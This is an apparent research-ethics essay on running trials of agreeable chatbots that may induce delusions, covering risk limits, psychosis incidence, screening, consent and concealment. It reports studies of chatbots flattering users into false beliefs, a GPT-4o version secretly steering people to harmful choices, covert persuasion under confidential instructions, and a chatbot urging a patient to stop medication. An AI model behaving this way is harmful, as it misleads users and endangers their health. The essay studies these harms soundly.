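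Experts disagree about whether agreeable chatbots cause delusions, but the disagreement is mostly about whether these chatbots are harmful or harmless. Few people think four weeks with one would improve anyone's judgement. It could have other benefits, such as comforting someone lonely, but the team is not running the trial to find them. The default arm is therefore the better choice for a participant who cares about thinking clearly.

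Ketamine researchers were not in equipoise either. They relied on participants' consent and the expectation that the symptoms would be brief. A chatbot trial has to rely on similar grounds, with less evidence that the symptoms would be brief.

Uncertainty still matters, because researchers would learn nothing from a trial whose result they already knew. But with no evidence of harm at all, the question would hardly justify a risky trial. The case for the trial is strongest when the suspicion of harm is serious but unproven, and it weakens as evidence accumulates in either direction.

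Equipoise fits much better when a trial makes the product less agreeable. That change might protect people, or it might annoy them and drive them to another product, so there are reasons to favor either arm.

### Whether there should be an upper limit

The Common Rule sets no maximum risk for adults who consent, so in principle, important enough knowledge could justify almost any risk. Some people think this is right, since adults are allowed to climb dangerous mountains and donate kidneys. *Risk Assessment and Management for Medically Complex Potential Living Kidney Donors* notes that removing a kidney is riskier than any routine examination, but that doctors still consider it acceptable. It would be odd to let people take that risk to help one patient but forbid a smaller risk that might help millions.

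The comparison with kidney donors is limited because surgeons know a good deal about what happens to donors, but nobody can yet tell a participant how likely a chatbot is to make her deluded. Delusion can also impair her judgement, which donating a kidney does not do, so she may see no reason to leave the trial.

An ethics committee can draw on several existing limits. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, forbids experiments when there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the doctors also serve as subjects. The bioethicist David Resnik proposed in 2012 that healthy volunteers should face no more than a 1% chance of serious harm. According to the article on kidney donors, Britain's Royal College of Physicians counts a risk as minimal if any chance of death or serious disability is no greater than that of a passenger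 on a scheduled flight, which is much lower than 1%.

Another approach gives more weight to how bad the harm would be than to how likely it is. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes grading research on deceptive AI systems from one to four on each of five scales, including severity, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected. The highest of the five grades determines the safeguards, so one serious danger is enough to require strict ones even if the other grades are low. The proposal is not about trials on people, but it suits a trial in which most participants would notice little and a few might become very ill.

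A 1% limit seems too high. Among 1,000 participants, it would allow ten to become seriously ill, which few committees would knowingly accept in a study of a consumer product. The flight standard may be so strict that no trial could show it complies. To see what either limit would mean in practice, a committee needs an estimate of how many participants will become ill.

### Counting the expected cases

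*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of how often adults develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. The average was 26.6 cases per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). A person-year is one person observed for one year, or 52 people observed for a week each.

Multiplying the number of people by the length of the trial in years and by the annual rate gives an estimate of how many cases would occur anyway. For 1,000 people over four weeks, the estimate is 1,000 × 4/52 × 26.6/100,000, or about 0.02 cases. The table compares this with an experiment in which a company gives an agreeable chatbot to five million users for two weeks. Nobody knows whether such a chatbot would raise the risk, so the last column assumes that the risk triples.

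| People exposed | Person-years | First episodes expected anyway | Additional episodes if the risk tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for four weeks | 77 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5 million for two weeks | about 192,000 | 51 | 102 |

These numbers are rough. The rates that Jongsma and colleagues collected varied greatly between studies, most of which were European. The expected number also depends on who takes part. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* reports a peak of 61.0 per 100,000 person-years among men aged 18 to 24, so a trial of only men that age would have more than twice as many cases. Screening would reduce the number. Many people are diagnosed only months after their symptoms begin, so the researchers would not see all the cases before the trial ended.

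Jongsma and colleagues' rate is much lower than OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of users a week, which includes mania and people who have been ill for years. They counted only first episodes, the kind a trial could cause in people who had been well.

Tripling the risk would give each of the five million users an additional chance of about one in 49,000 of becoming psychotic. This is far below Resnik's 1% limit, but across the whole trial it would make 102 more people seriously ill. A limit on individual risk does not limit the total harm, so a committee reviewing a very large trial should consider both.

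### What no cases among a thousand people would show

The small trial, by contrast, would probably miss an increase in risk. Even if the agreeable chatbot tripled the risk of psychosis, the expected number of cases among the 1,000 people who used it would be 0.06, and there would be a 94% chance of seeing none. The researchers might then correctly report that nobody became psychotic, but this would be very weak evidence about the chatbot's effect.

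The rule of thumb applied earlier to the Yale ketamine record, known as the rule of three, shows how much risk can remain when a study finds no cases of illness. If each person has a probability *p* of becoming ill, the chance that none of *n* people does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. With no cases among 1,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

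A rate of 0.3% over four weeks would be almost 150 times the normal rate of first psychosis. If the trial found no cases but the true rate was 0.3%, and a company then released the chatbot to five million people, 15,000 of them would become psychotic. There is no reason to expect a rate that high, but a trial of 1,000 people could not rule it out. The rule also assumes that the researchers would notice every case, including those among people who dropped out.

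The same formula gives the number of participants needed to check the proposed limits. Researchers would need about 300 participants with no cases among them to rule out a 1% risk, and three million to rule out a risk of one in a million, which is still greater than the risk of dying on a typical scheduled flight.

By the same standard formula as before, a team would need to recruit roughly 380,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripled risk over four weeks. If the risk did triple, about 16 people in the agreeable arm would become psychotic because of the trial. Making the trial shorter or recruiting people at lower risk would not reduce this number, because a trial that uses psychosis as its outcome has to cause a certain number of cases to detect the harm, and the team would need more participants to reach that number.

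This is the main reason to use a proxy outcome such as overconfidence, which can shift a little in almost everyone. A trial needs roughly 400 people in each arm to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of the effects Ibrahim and colleagues found. The 1,000 in the proposed protocol would be more than enough. The researchers can also stop the trial while the changes are still small.

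The drawback of a proxy is that the researchers must assume that whatever shifts it also makes delusions more likely. A chatbot could make thousands of people a little overconfident without making anyone deluded. Since the knowledge gained has to justify the whole risk, the committee should ask the team for its evidence that the proxy is linked to delusions. If the team has none, it could look for some without exposing anyone, for instance by checking the chat logs of people who became deluded to see whether they grew overconfident first.

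## Who should be kept out, and who should be let in

A conversation that makes most people slightly overconfident might trigger an illness in someone else. Researchers can reduce this risk by excluding the people most likely to be harmed. The evidence about who those people are comes mostly from patient records, single cases and older research on psychosis. It is good enough to identify who needs caution, but not to estimate each person's risk.

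### Who seems to be at risk

The most systematic data come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022 (*JAMA Psychiatry*, October 2026). Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they classified 28 of these people, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases, and rarely that it had set off new ones. But the symptoms were often recent, since 61% of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode.

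Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers". *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often ask a search engine about their strange perceptions, and can now ask a chatbot instead.

The figure of 0.013% probably understates the problem. The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and had three raters read the notes. This method could find a case only if the notes mentioned a chatbot. Many of the 215,712 patients may never have used one, and the study missed people who became deluded without seeking treatment. It also covers a single medical centre, and nobody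 has clinically validated its rating system.

The 61% is the share of cases that were in a first episode, not the risk to a first-episode patient. Among 28 other patients, who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, only 29% were in a first episode, which suggests a link between first episodes and chatbot use. But age could explain some of that link, because first-episode patients and heavy chatbot users both tend to be young. Doctors may also ask more questions about what came before a new psychosis, and so record chatbot use more often.

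Past psychosis or mania is a good reason to exclude someone even without better numbers, because the main suspicion is that chatbots amplify existing illness. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews 35 sources, including a Danish series of 38 psychiatric patients whose delusions, mania or other symptoms worsened alongside their chatbot use. The series cannot show how many similar patients used a chatbot without trouble, but the Vanderbilt raters found 17 patients with psychosis whose interactions with chatbots seemed neutral.

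The evidence on family history comes from research on psychosis in general, not from studies of chatbot users. *Human Hallucinogen Research* (Johnson, Richards and Griffiths, 2008) cites data showing that even second-degree relatives of someone with schizophrenia, such as grandchildren and nieces, are about six times as likely as other people to develop it.

Drugs and sleep loss often occur together in the case reports, as they did in Ms. A's. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who, according to a summary by Abesadze and colleagues, became paranoid after long hours of work with AI tools and very little sleep. He used cannabis and anabolic steroids, and had had a drug-induced psychosis before. That history matters because people who have had a drug-induced psychosis often develop a lasting psychotic illness later. *Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced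 psychosis* (Sabé, Sulstarova and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which this happened to about a third of people with a cannabis-induced psychosis and about a fifth of those with an amphetamine-induced one.

*Experimental Sleep Deprivation Results in Diminished Perceptual Stability Independently of Psychosis Proneness* found that sleep loss made people's perception less stable whether or not they were prone to psychosis. Unstable perception is far from delusion, but the result suggests that turning away people with unusual beliefs is not enough to deal with sleep loss.

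Isolation is harder to interpret, so it is a reason to watch someone closely rather than turn them away. Abesadze and colleagues describe a 19-year-old in his first episode who talked to a chatbot called Noah for several hours a day and believed it was the only one who understood him. It encouraged him to stop his antipsychotic medication. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him reconnect with people. But *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* notes that withdrawal is also an early warning sign of illness. In Ibrahim's trial, the average effects of a sycophantic chatbot were no larger among people with weaker social ties.

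Youth is a risk factor partly because the first signs of schizophrenia usually appear in adolescence or early adulthood, which *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes are also the ages of heaviest AI use. A first trial does not need participants under 18. It could reduce the risk further by setting the minimum age at 30, but that would exclude many of the people developers most need to know about.

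### Exclusion rules from psychedelic research

Researchers who give volunteers psilocybin or LSD face a similar problem, because these drugs can occasionally bring on a psychosis that lasts for days or months. The guidelines by Johnson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University rely mainly on careful selection to prevent this. A trained interviewer takes a full psychiatric history, and the researchers exclude anyone who has had schizophrenia, another psychotic disorder or bipolar disorder, as well as anyone with a first- or second-degree relative who has had one of these illnesses.

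In their studies of healthy volunteers, they also turned away people with recent major depression or drug dependence, or with a current condition such as panic disorder. They did this partly because researchers might mistake the symptoms of an existing disorder for effects of the drug. A chatbot team could make the same mistake.

A 1960 survey by Sidney Cohen gives some support to the family-history rule. Cohen asked researchers about bad reactions to LSD and mescaline. Those who replied reported one psychotic reaction that lasted more than 48 hours among 1,200 participants who were not patients. The person affected was the identical twin of someone with schizophrenia, so the rule would have kept them out. However, one case is weak evidence of how well the rule works in general, and 18 of the 62 researchers never replied.

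Some newer trials are stricter. *Safety, feasibility, tolerability, and clinical effects of repeated psilocybin dosing*, a protocol for a trial in obsessive-compulsive disorder, excludes people who don't know their biological family's medical history, for instance because they were adopted. It also excludes people who use cannabis or tobacco more than twice a week, and requires urine tests for other drugs.

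A trial that makes a chatbot more agreeable could adopt most of these rules. Johnson's team did not automatically exclude people whose only psychosis was drug-induced, but a chatbot trial should, because these people often become ill again.

Even then, a psychiatric history might not be enough. Ms. A had never been psychotic or manic. Pierre and colleagues list two illnesses in her family, her mother's anxiety disorder and her grandfather's obsessive-compulsive disorder. Her own depression might have excluded her, depending on how recent it was. A team that also asked about stimulants and the previous night's sleep would have had two more chances to identify her as at risk.

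### From questionnaire to interview

Interviewing every applicant takes a lot of trained staff, so researchers usually start with a questionnaire and interview only the people whose answers raise concern. They are often looking for people at clinical high risk, who have either mild or very brief psychotic symptoms, or a family history of psychosis together with a marked decline in functioning. According to *Evaluating the Prodromal Questionnaire-16 for Screening and Prediction of Psychosis* (Basic, Begeer and Ziermans, 2026), 20% to 30% of people in clinical high-risk groups develop psychosis within three years.

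The 16-item Prodromal Questionnaire (PQ-16) asks people to mark statements true or false. Nine concern odd perceptions, five concern suspicion or unusual thoughts, and two concern negative symptoms. Someone who marks at least six as true usually goes on to an interview. The interview is necessary because the questionnaire cannot distinguish high risk from psychosis itself, as *Psychotic-Like Experiences* points out.

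The Peters Delusions Inventory focuses on beliefs, with 21 questions such as "Do you ever feel as if there is a conspiracy against you?" For each yes, the person rates how distressing the belief is, how much they think about it and how convinced they are, on scales from 1 to 5. A team could use the inventory to screen applicants and to measure changes during the trial.

*The neurobiology of schizotypy* explains that distress, rather than the number of odd beliefs, separates healthy people from those with clinical delusions. A chatbot team should be careful about screening by distress, because a user who thinks she has made a great discovery may be delighted. In *Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis* (Loch, Ara and colleagues, 2025), which used a sample from São Paulo, distress ratings identified high-risk people no better than a count of the PQ-16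 items they had marked true, and possibly worse. Ratings of conviction may be more useful for a chatbot trial.

Sensitivity is the share of high-risk people a questionnaire flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else it lets through. In the Dutch study that introduced the PQ-16, both were 87%, but the participants were seeking help for their mental health.

The PQ-16 did much worse online. McDonald, Christoforidou and colleagues (2018), in *Using Online Screening in the General Population to Detect Participants*, recruited mostly through emails, posters and flyers in Scotland. About 2,300 people completed the questionnaires, and 52% reached the PQ-16 cut-off. The PQ-16 had a sensitivity of 81% but a specificity of only 44% when checked against 351 interviews. People with unusual experiences were probably more likely to respond, so the figures might differ in a chatbot trial. Loch's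 team raised the cut-off to eight, but specificity was still only 54%.

The questionnaire can also flag people wrongly. Basic and colleagues found that 34% of 1,686 autistic adults reached the cut-off, perhaps partly because some questions pick up the sensory differences that come with autism. A team that rejected everyone who reached it would lose about a third of its autistic applicants, many of them for no good reason.

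### An example with 10,000 applicants

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply to join a trial and 1% of them are at high risk. The team screens them with a questionnaire whose sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, close to the Dutch result.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At high risk | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Not at high risk | 1,485 | 8,415 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,570 | 8,430 | 10,000 |

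The questionnaire flags 1,570 people, of whom only 85, or about one in 18, are at high risk, and it misses 15 others who are. With McDonald's figures, it would flag 5,625 people and miss 19 who are at high risk.

A trial with more applicants than it needs can tolerate this many false alarms more easily than a clinic looking for patients to treat, where they would be a serious problem. Screening lowers the share of high-risk people from 1% among the applicants to 0.18% among the 8,430 let through. If the team then picks 800 of them at random, it should expect one or two to be at high risk. The team can interview all 800 before exposing anyone, which takes fewer interviews than checking everyone who was flagged.

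### What to tell the people it flags

About 95% of the flagged people in this example are not at high risk. If the team told everyone flagged that they had screened positive for psychosis risk, it would needlessly frighten some 1,500 people. Loch and colleagues warn about this fear and the stigma that can come with it.

Saying nothing would be worse for some people. McDonald and colleagues found eight people who were in a first psychotic episode and had never had contact with mental health services. A team that finds someone like this has to help them get treatment, whether or not they can join the trial.

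A sensible first message would tell the person that their answers do not fit this study, that many healthy people have such experiences, and that a clinician is available if the experiences worry them or get stronger. The team should follow up sooner with anyone whose answers suggest current psychosis or danger. If an interview confirms high risk, a clinician should explain in person what this means, including that most people at high risk do not develop psychosis within three years, and offer a referral.

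A team whose experiment might make people ill needs to know participants' names, roughly where they are and whom to call in an emergency. This is difficult on recruitment platforms that hide participants' identities. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed young adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers gave everyone information about crisis support but did not know who the participants were, which was reasonable for a survey.

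### Applicants who give false answers

Paid participants have a reason to hide anything that would disqualify them. Researchers can weaken this incentive by paying people for the screening. Cheng and colleagues did this in their live experiment, paying $12 an hour to the 881 of 1,713 recruits who did not pass. But a four-week trial might pay hundreds of dollars, so an applicant could still gain a lot by lying.

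It helps to mix questions about psychiatric history, drugs and sleep with other health questions, without revealing which answers lead to rejection. The team can repeat some questions in the interview and look for contradictions. For a higher-risk trial, it should also ask permission to see medical records or speak to a relative or friend, as ketamine researchers did. Requiring a relative or friend would exclude people who have nobody to name, and they may be the ones who rely most on a chatbot. For them, a weekly call from a clinician could replace some of the protection a relative or friend would provide.

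Some people give wrong answers in good faith. An applicant may insist that an old diagnosis was a mistake, and she may be right. *Psychological Screening for Exceptional Environments* describes a programme that screened healthy volunteers for sleep laboratory studies done in isolation. The programme rarely had the time or records to investigate such disputes, so it always accepted the judgement of the clinician who had treated the applicant. This rule will exclude some healthy people, but a chatbot trial can do without them.

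A person who is already deluded may also answer no to a question about strange beliefs because hers do not seem strange to her. This can happen whether or not she is paid, and a consistency check would not catch it, but an interviewer might by asking what she has been discussing with her chatbot.

### Screening again during the trial

Even an applicant who answers the screening questions honestly may start a stimulant, lose her job or stop sleeping within two weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of chatbot users who drift into delusion over days or weeks, so a single check at the start would miss much of the risk.

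Before each session, the team could ask participants about the previous night's sleep and any new drugs, and postpone if someone has hardly slept. Once a week, participants could repeat a few questions from the Peters inventory. Staff should compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, because a sharp rise in conviction may matter even if the total is still below the cut-off.

Repeated screening can distort the results if the chatbot affects what the team screens for. If the agreeable chatbot keeps people up late, for example, the team will postpone more sessions in that arm, and the people most affected will spend less time with the chatbot. The team should therefore apply the same rules in every arm, record each postponement, and count lost sleep as an outcome of the trial.

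### The people a safe trial leaves out

Screening protects people, but it also excludes the kind of people the case reports describe. The rules from psychedelic research would exclude the patients in the Vanderbilt study, most of whom already had symptoms that a chatbot could worsen. If a chatbot's agreement harms only people like them, a trial of screened adults will find no harm. A company might present that result as evidence that its chatbot is safe for everyone.

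Vulnerable people also make up a sizeable share of heavy users. In the survey by Buck and Maheux, 28% of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 scored above a provisional cut-off for elevated psychosis risk. Among the 113 people who used chatbots several times a day, the figure was 47%. Most people above the cut-off would probably not meet the criteria for high risk in an interview, and the survey cannot show whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first. But a trial that excluded everyone above the cut-off would miss almost half of the most frequent users in this sample.

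One response is to exclude vulnerable people permanently and study them only through records. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that psychiatrists hope to learn from patients' chat logs, although logs alone cannot establish cause. Permanent exclusion also does not keep vulnerable people away from chatbots, which they can still use at home.

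Researchers could also admit some vulnerable people later, under clinical care. Psychedelic researchers are debating a similar change. *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry* reports growing doubts about excluding everyone with a family history, and proposals to grade people's risk instead. Sabé and colleagues even suggest that schizophrenia need not always rule someone out. In uncontrolled trials that included people with schizophrenia, 3.8% developed long-lasting psychotic symptoms, compared with 0.6% of participants in randomised trials. But most of the studies were of low quality, and Sabé and colleagues recommend caution until the evidence improves.

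The argument for relaxing the exclusion rules is also weaker for chatbots than for psychedelics. A psychedelic might relieve a patient's depression, so excluding her could deny her a treatment. Nobody expects a more agreeable chatbot to treat psychosis, and it could interfere with treatment, as in the case of the 19-year-old whose chatbot advised him to stop his medication.

Grading people by risk could still work for very mild exposures. Once trials in low-risk adults had shown that false beliefs fade, a team could invite people with an affected relative but no symptoms to play the 2-4-6 number game in a clinic, and test whether confirming examples raise their confidence more than other people's. This trial would have to be larger. With equal groups, detecting a difference between the groups' responses takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall response of the same size.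 If the basic comparison needed 400 people per arm, this one would need 1,600 per arm.

People who have been psychotic or manic should not receive a chatbot more agreeable than the one they already use. The best option for them is a trial that only lowers agreeableness, because it might help them directly and would test what their doctors want to know, whether a less agreeable chatbot would keep them healthier. Both arms would need regular clinical care, an independent check that each person can consent, and gradual changes to the chatbot, since a sudden change might reinforce a delusion.

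Such a trial could even use psychosis as its outcome, because psychosis is much more common among people at high risk. If 10% of them would become psychotic within a year, the standard formula gives about 430 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. That would be a very large effect, since many of these people would become ill whatever chatbot they used. Detecting a fall to 8% would take about 3,200 people in each arm. McDonald and colleagues found 101 high-risk people in almost three years, so many clinics would have to work together. A smaller trial could measure changes in conviction instead, and doctors would still learn more about these patients from it than from a large trial that excluded them.

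## Consent, concealment and debriefing

Consent is valid only if a person has the relevant information, understands it, can weigh it and is free to refuse. Clicking "accept" on a product's terms of service hardly meets that standard. The Common Rule asks researchers to provide the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, which would surely include the risk that the study will leave participants convinced of something false.

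However, telling participants to expect flattery may change the result. If they discount it, the researchers will measure its effect on people who are on their guard. The effect on ordinary users may be much larger.

### What a warning does to the result

Orchinik and Rand (2026) measured how much a warning reduces a chatbot's political influence in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds about housing policy or another political issue. Some first read a few sentences explaining that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

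If a cut of that size halved an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the four-week protocol would need almost 1,600 people in each arm rather than 1,000.

Researchers may not be able to avoid this by being vague, because one of the experiments suggests that a vague warning can weaken the result nearly as much as a frank one. Some participants got the general warning and also learned which way the chatbot would argue. The extra detail made no significant difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one.

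A warning might weaken the effect less in a trial of sycophancy. Orchinik and Rand studied single conversations in which the chatbot argued against people, and most people are more willing to resist a chatbot that disagrees with them than one that flatters them. A warning read on the first day may also have little influence by the fourth week. A warning that weakens the effect also reduces the harm to participants. If people become overconfident despite the warning, users who never received one are probably at risk too, but a null result would be hard to interpret.

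### What the rules allow

Researchers have three main options for what to tell participants. Full disclosure means telling people before they join what the chatbot does and how it might affect them. In authorised deception, people agree in advance that the researchers will mislead them about something or withhold it until the end. In concealment with later disclosure, people learn only afterwards that the researchers hid something from them.

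The Code of Federal Regulations allows authorised deception under its exemption for benign behavioural interventions. Participants must agree in advance, knowing that the researchers will mislead them about the study's nature or purposes, or leave them unaware of these. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) explains that the exemption is for research with a low risk of harm, in which the advance agreement respects people's autonomy. Brown University advises its researchers to tell participants that some parts of the study will be explained only after it ends. This would suit the 2-4-6 number game, where the hidden part is that the chatbot picks examples to fit the player's guess.

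Someone who agrees to be misled about "some aspect" of a study assumes that the aspect is minor. If the researchers hid a risk of delusion, she did not agree to that risk.

When a study isn't exempt, researchers can't withhold information covered by the consent requirements unless the committee waives or alters those requirements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the committee can do so only if the research would be impracticable without the change and the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Whenever appropriate, the researchers must also give participants the missing information afterwards. The research must also pose no more than minimal risk, according to Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure*.

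The four-week protocol exceeds minimal risk, so the team cannot use a waiver to conceal the danger. University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) also limits deception to minimal-risk studies and prohibits it about anything that would affect people's willingness to take part. University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* gives the committee more discretion, stating that it "may choose" to reject a riskier study that withholds such information.

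Psychologists also have a professional code, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Its standard on deception, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints from an earlier edition, allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. It also forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

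The distress rule fits this subject badly. A delusion can make someone happy, so a team could argue that it expects no severe distress. The rule should also cover lasting false beliefs. The American Psychological Association was still revising its code in August 2026, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*, so it has an opportunity to make this change.

Another argument against concealment is specific to psychosis. When Ms. A entered hospital, she believed that ChatGPT was testing her. A participant in a concealed trial who came to believe this would be right. The debriefing would then confirm a suspicion that doctors might otherwise treat as a symptom, and the participant would hear it from people who had just admitted to the deception.

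The best option for the four-week protocol is to tell participants about the risk but not which chatbot they have. People in drug trials routinely agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and their consent is still considered valid because they know the risks of both.

### Two experiments that used concealment

Concealment is easier to defend when participants have little to lose. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) told 233 people that they were in a study of personalised AI advice. Some of them used a version of GPT-4o with the hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful choice. In scenarios about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, people with this version switched to a harmful option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.8% for people with a neutral version.

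The scenarios were hypothetical, so no real friendships were at risk. The researchers also excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, and afterwards told participants the study's real purpose and the best choice in each scenario. But about 86% of the people who used the manipulative version for emotional problems found it helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral version. Researchers who conceal a manipulation therefore cannot rely on participants to notice it and protect themselves.

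*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a much longer experiment that used people's ordinary conversations. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three arms. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot in one arm had confidential instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two arms used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

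Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The covert persuasion didn't reach 40% of the people assigned to it, because the chatbot never mentioned basic income to them. Even so, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them.

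The consent form stated that participants might encounter persuasive information. This was true, but a participant could easily have expected a news article rather than a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against her. The difference between what people agreed to and what happened is tolerable when the subject is a policy opinion, but the same wording would be far too weak for a trial in which the chatbot might persuade someone that she can talk to the dead.

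The ethics committees of Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. If they used the exemption for benign behavioural interventions, their decision is hard to reconcile with SACHRP's view that even two weeks is too long for that exemption. Other committees should not treat the decision as a precedent for exempting studies that expose participants to eight weeks of flattery.

In an earlier pilot on the same service, the team instructed the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, but to drop the argument at once if the user showed distress or any sign of crisis. It would be worth giving an agreeable chatbot a similar instruction, triggered by signs of delusion as well as distress.

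### A passage for the consent form

If the four-week protocol discloses the risk and conceals only the assignment, the central part of its consent form could read:

> This study tests whether a chatbot that agrees with people too much can make them believe things that are not true. You will use one of two chatbots for four weeks. One of them agrees with people more than ordinary chatbots do, and it may tell you that you are right when you are wrong. We will not tell you which one you have until you finish. You could become convinced of something false. It might be about yourself, your work or someone close to you, and it might feel like good news. You may not notice, because a false belief feels just like a true one. Some people have become seriously ill during long conversations with agreeable chatbots. We do not know whether the chatbots caused this, how likely it is to happen to you, or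 how long it would last. The study is not meant to help you. You can stop at any time and keep the pay you have earned. Before you start, we will ask you to name someone we can call if we are worried about you.

This is blunter than most consent forms, and it will put some people off. Losing them is better than repeating the mistake of the UCLA form, which did not tell patients that most of them would probably get worse.

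Participants also have to understand the passage. The team could ask each person to explain the main risk in her own words, as the Maryland ketamine researchers did. "The chatbot might give me wrong facts" would be a poor answer, because it leaves out the possibility that she will confidently believe them. The committee can send someone to observe these conversations, and should do so for a study this unusual.

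The team could also run the number game with two randomly assigned consent forms to measure how much the frank wording weakens its results, without hiding a serious risk from anyone. One form would describe what the chatbot does, and the other would say only that the researchers are withholding something. If confirming examples raise confidence by about the same amount in both groups, the team has little scientific reason to be vague in the riskier trial.

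### Whether a warning protects people

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether knowing about a chatbot's flattery helps the user. The simulated user starts at 50:50 between two possibilities, such as vaccines being safe or dangerous, and updates her belief perfectly by Bayes' rule.

In each round, she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. With probability π, it replies sycophantically, reporting whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces, chosen at random. She then updates her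 belief before the next round.

A user who trusts the chatbot treats every reply as honest evidence, so each reply multiplies her odds for the possibility it favours by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Once 12 more replies have favoured the false answer than opposed it, she will be at least 99% sure of it, because 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π and counted how many spiralled within 100 rounds. These spirals were very rare with an honest chatbot. The rate rose with π and reached half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic.

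The user then gets a warning that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She knows how it would choose sycophantic replies, but not how often it does so. As the conversation goes on, she estimates this rate, π, along with the answer to her original question. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with whatever she says, she gives its replies less weight.

The warning greatly reduced spirals at every level of sycophancy. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, warned users still spiralled significantly more often than users of an honest chatbot. At higher levels the rate of spirals fell again, because users can easily detect constant flattery, whereas moderate flattery is mixed with enough honest replies to keep them listening. An earlier study that Chandra and colleagues cite put the rate of sycophancy in leading models at 50% to 70%.

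A chatbot that selected only from true facts misled warned users more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a flattering chatbot. This is reasonable as far as reasoning ability goes, since real people reason less well. But the simulated user can consult only the chatbot, while a real participant can ask a friend or look something up, so she may do better than the model predicts unless she relies on the chatbot alone. The paper also cites two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and kept spiralling anyway.

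The consent passage would therefore respect participants' choice but might not keep them safe. A committee should not accept a higher dose just because participants know about it. Nor should it assume that a subtler chatbot is safer for people who have read the warning, since warned users in the model were worse off with moderate flattery than with constant flattery.

### When a participant trusts the chatbot more than the researchers

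When a participant consents on the first day, researchers assume she will remain able to change her mind about taking part. To make a valid decision, she has to be able to understand the facts, see how they apply to her, reason about them and state a choice. A growing delusion can damage the second ability while leaving the others intact. For example, she may correctly explain that the chatbot flatters people but say that in her case it is right.

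The participant's trust may also have shifted by then. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people's trust in AI rose after a chatbot argued for a false conspiracy theory, and slightly more than after a chatbot argued against one. If a researcher writes to say that she is worried, the participant may paste the message into the chatbot and ask what to make of it. An agreeable chatbot might then help her dismiss the researcher's concern. The chatbot should therefore have a fixed instruction to support any safety message from the team, and a person should deliver serious concerns by phone.

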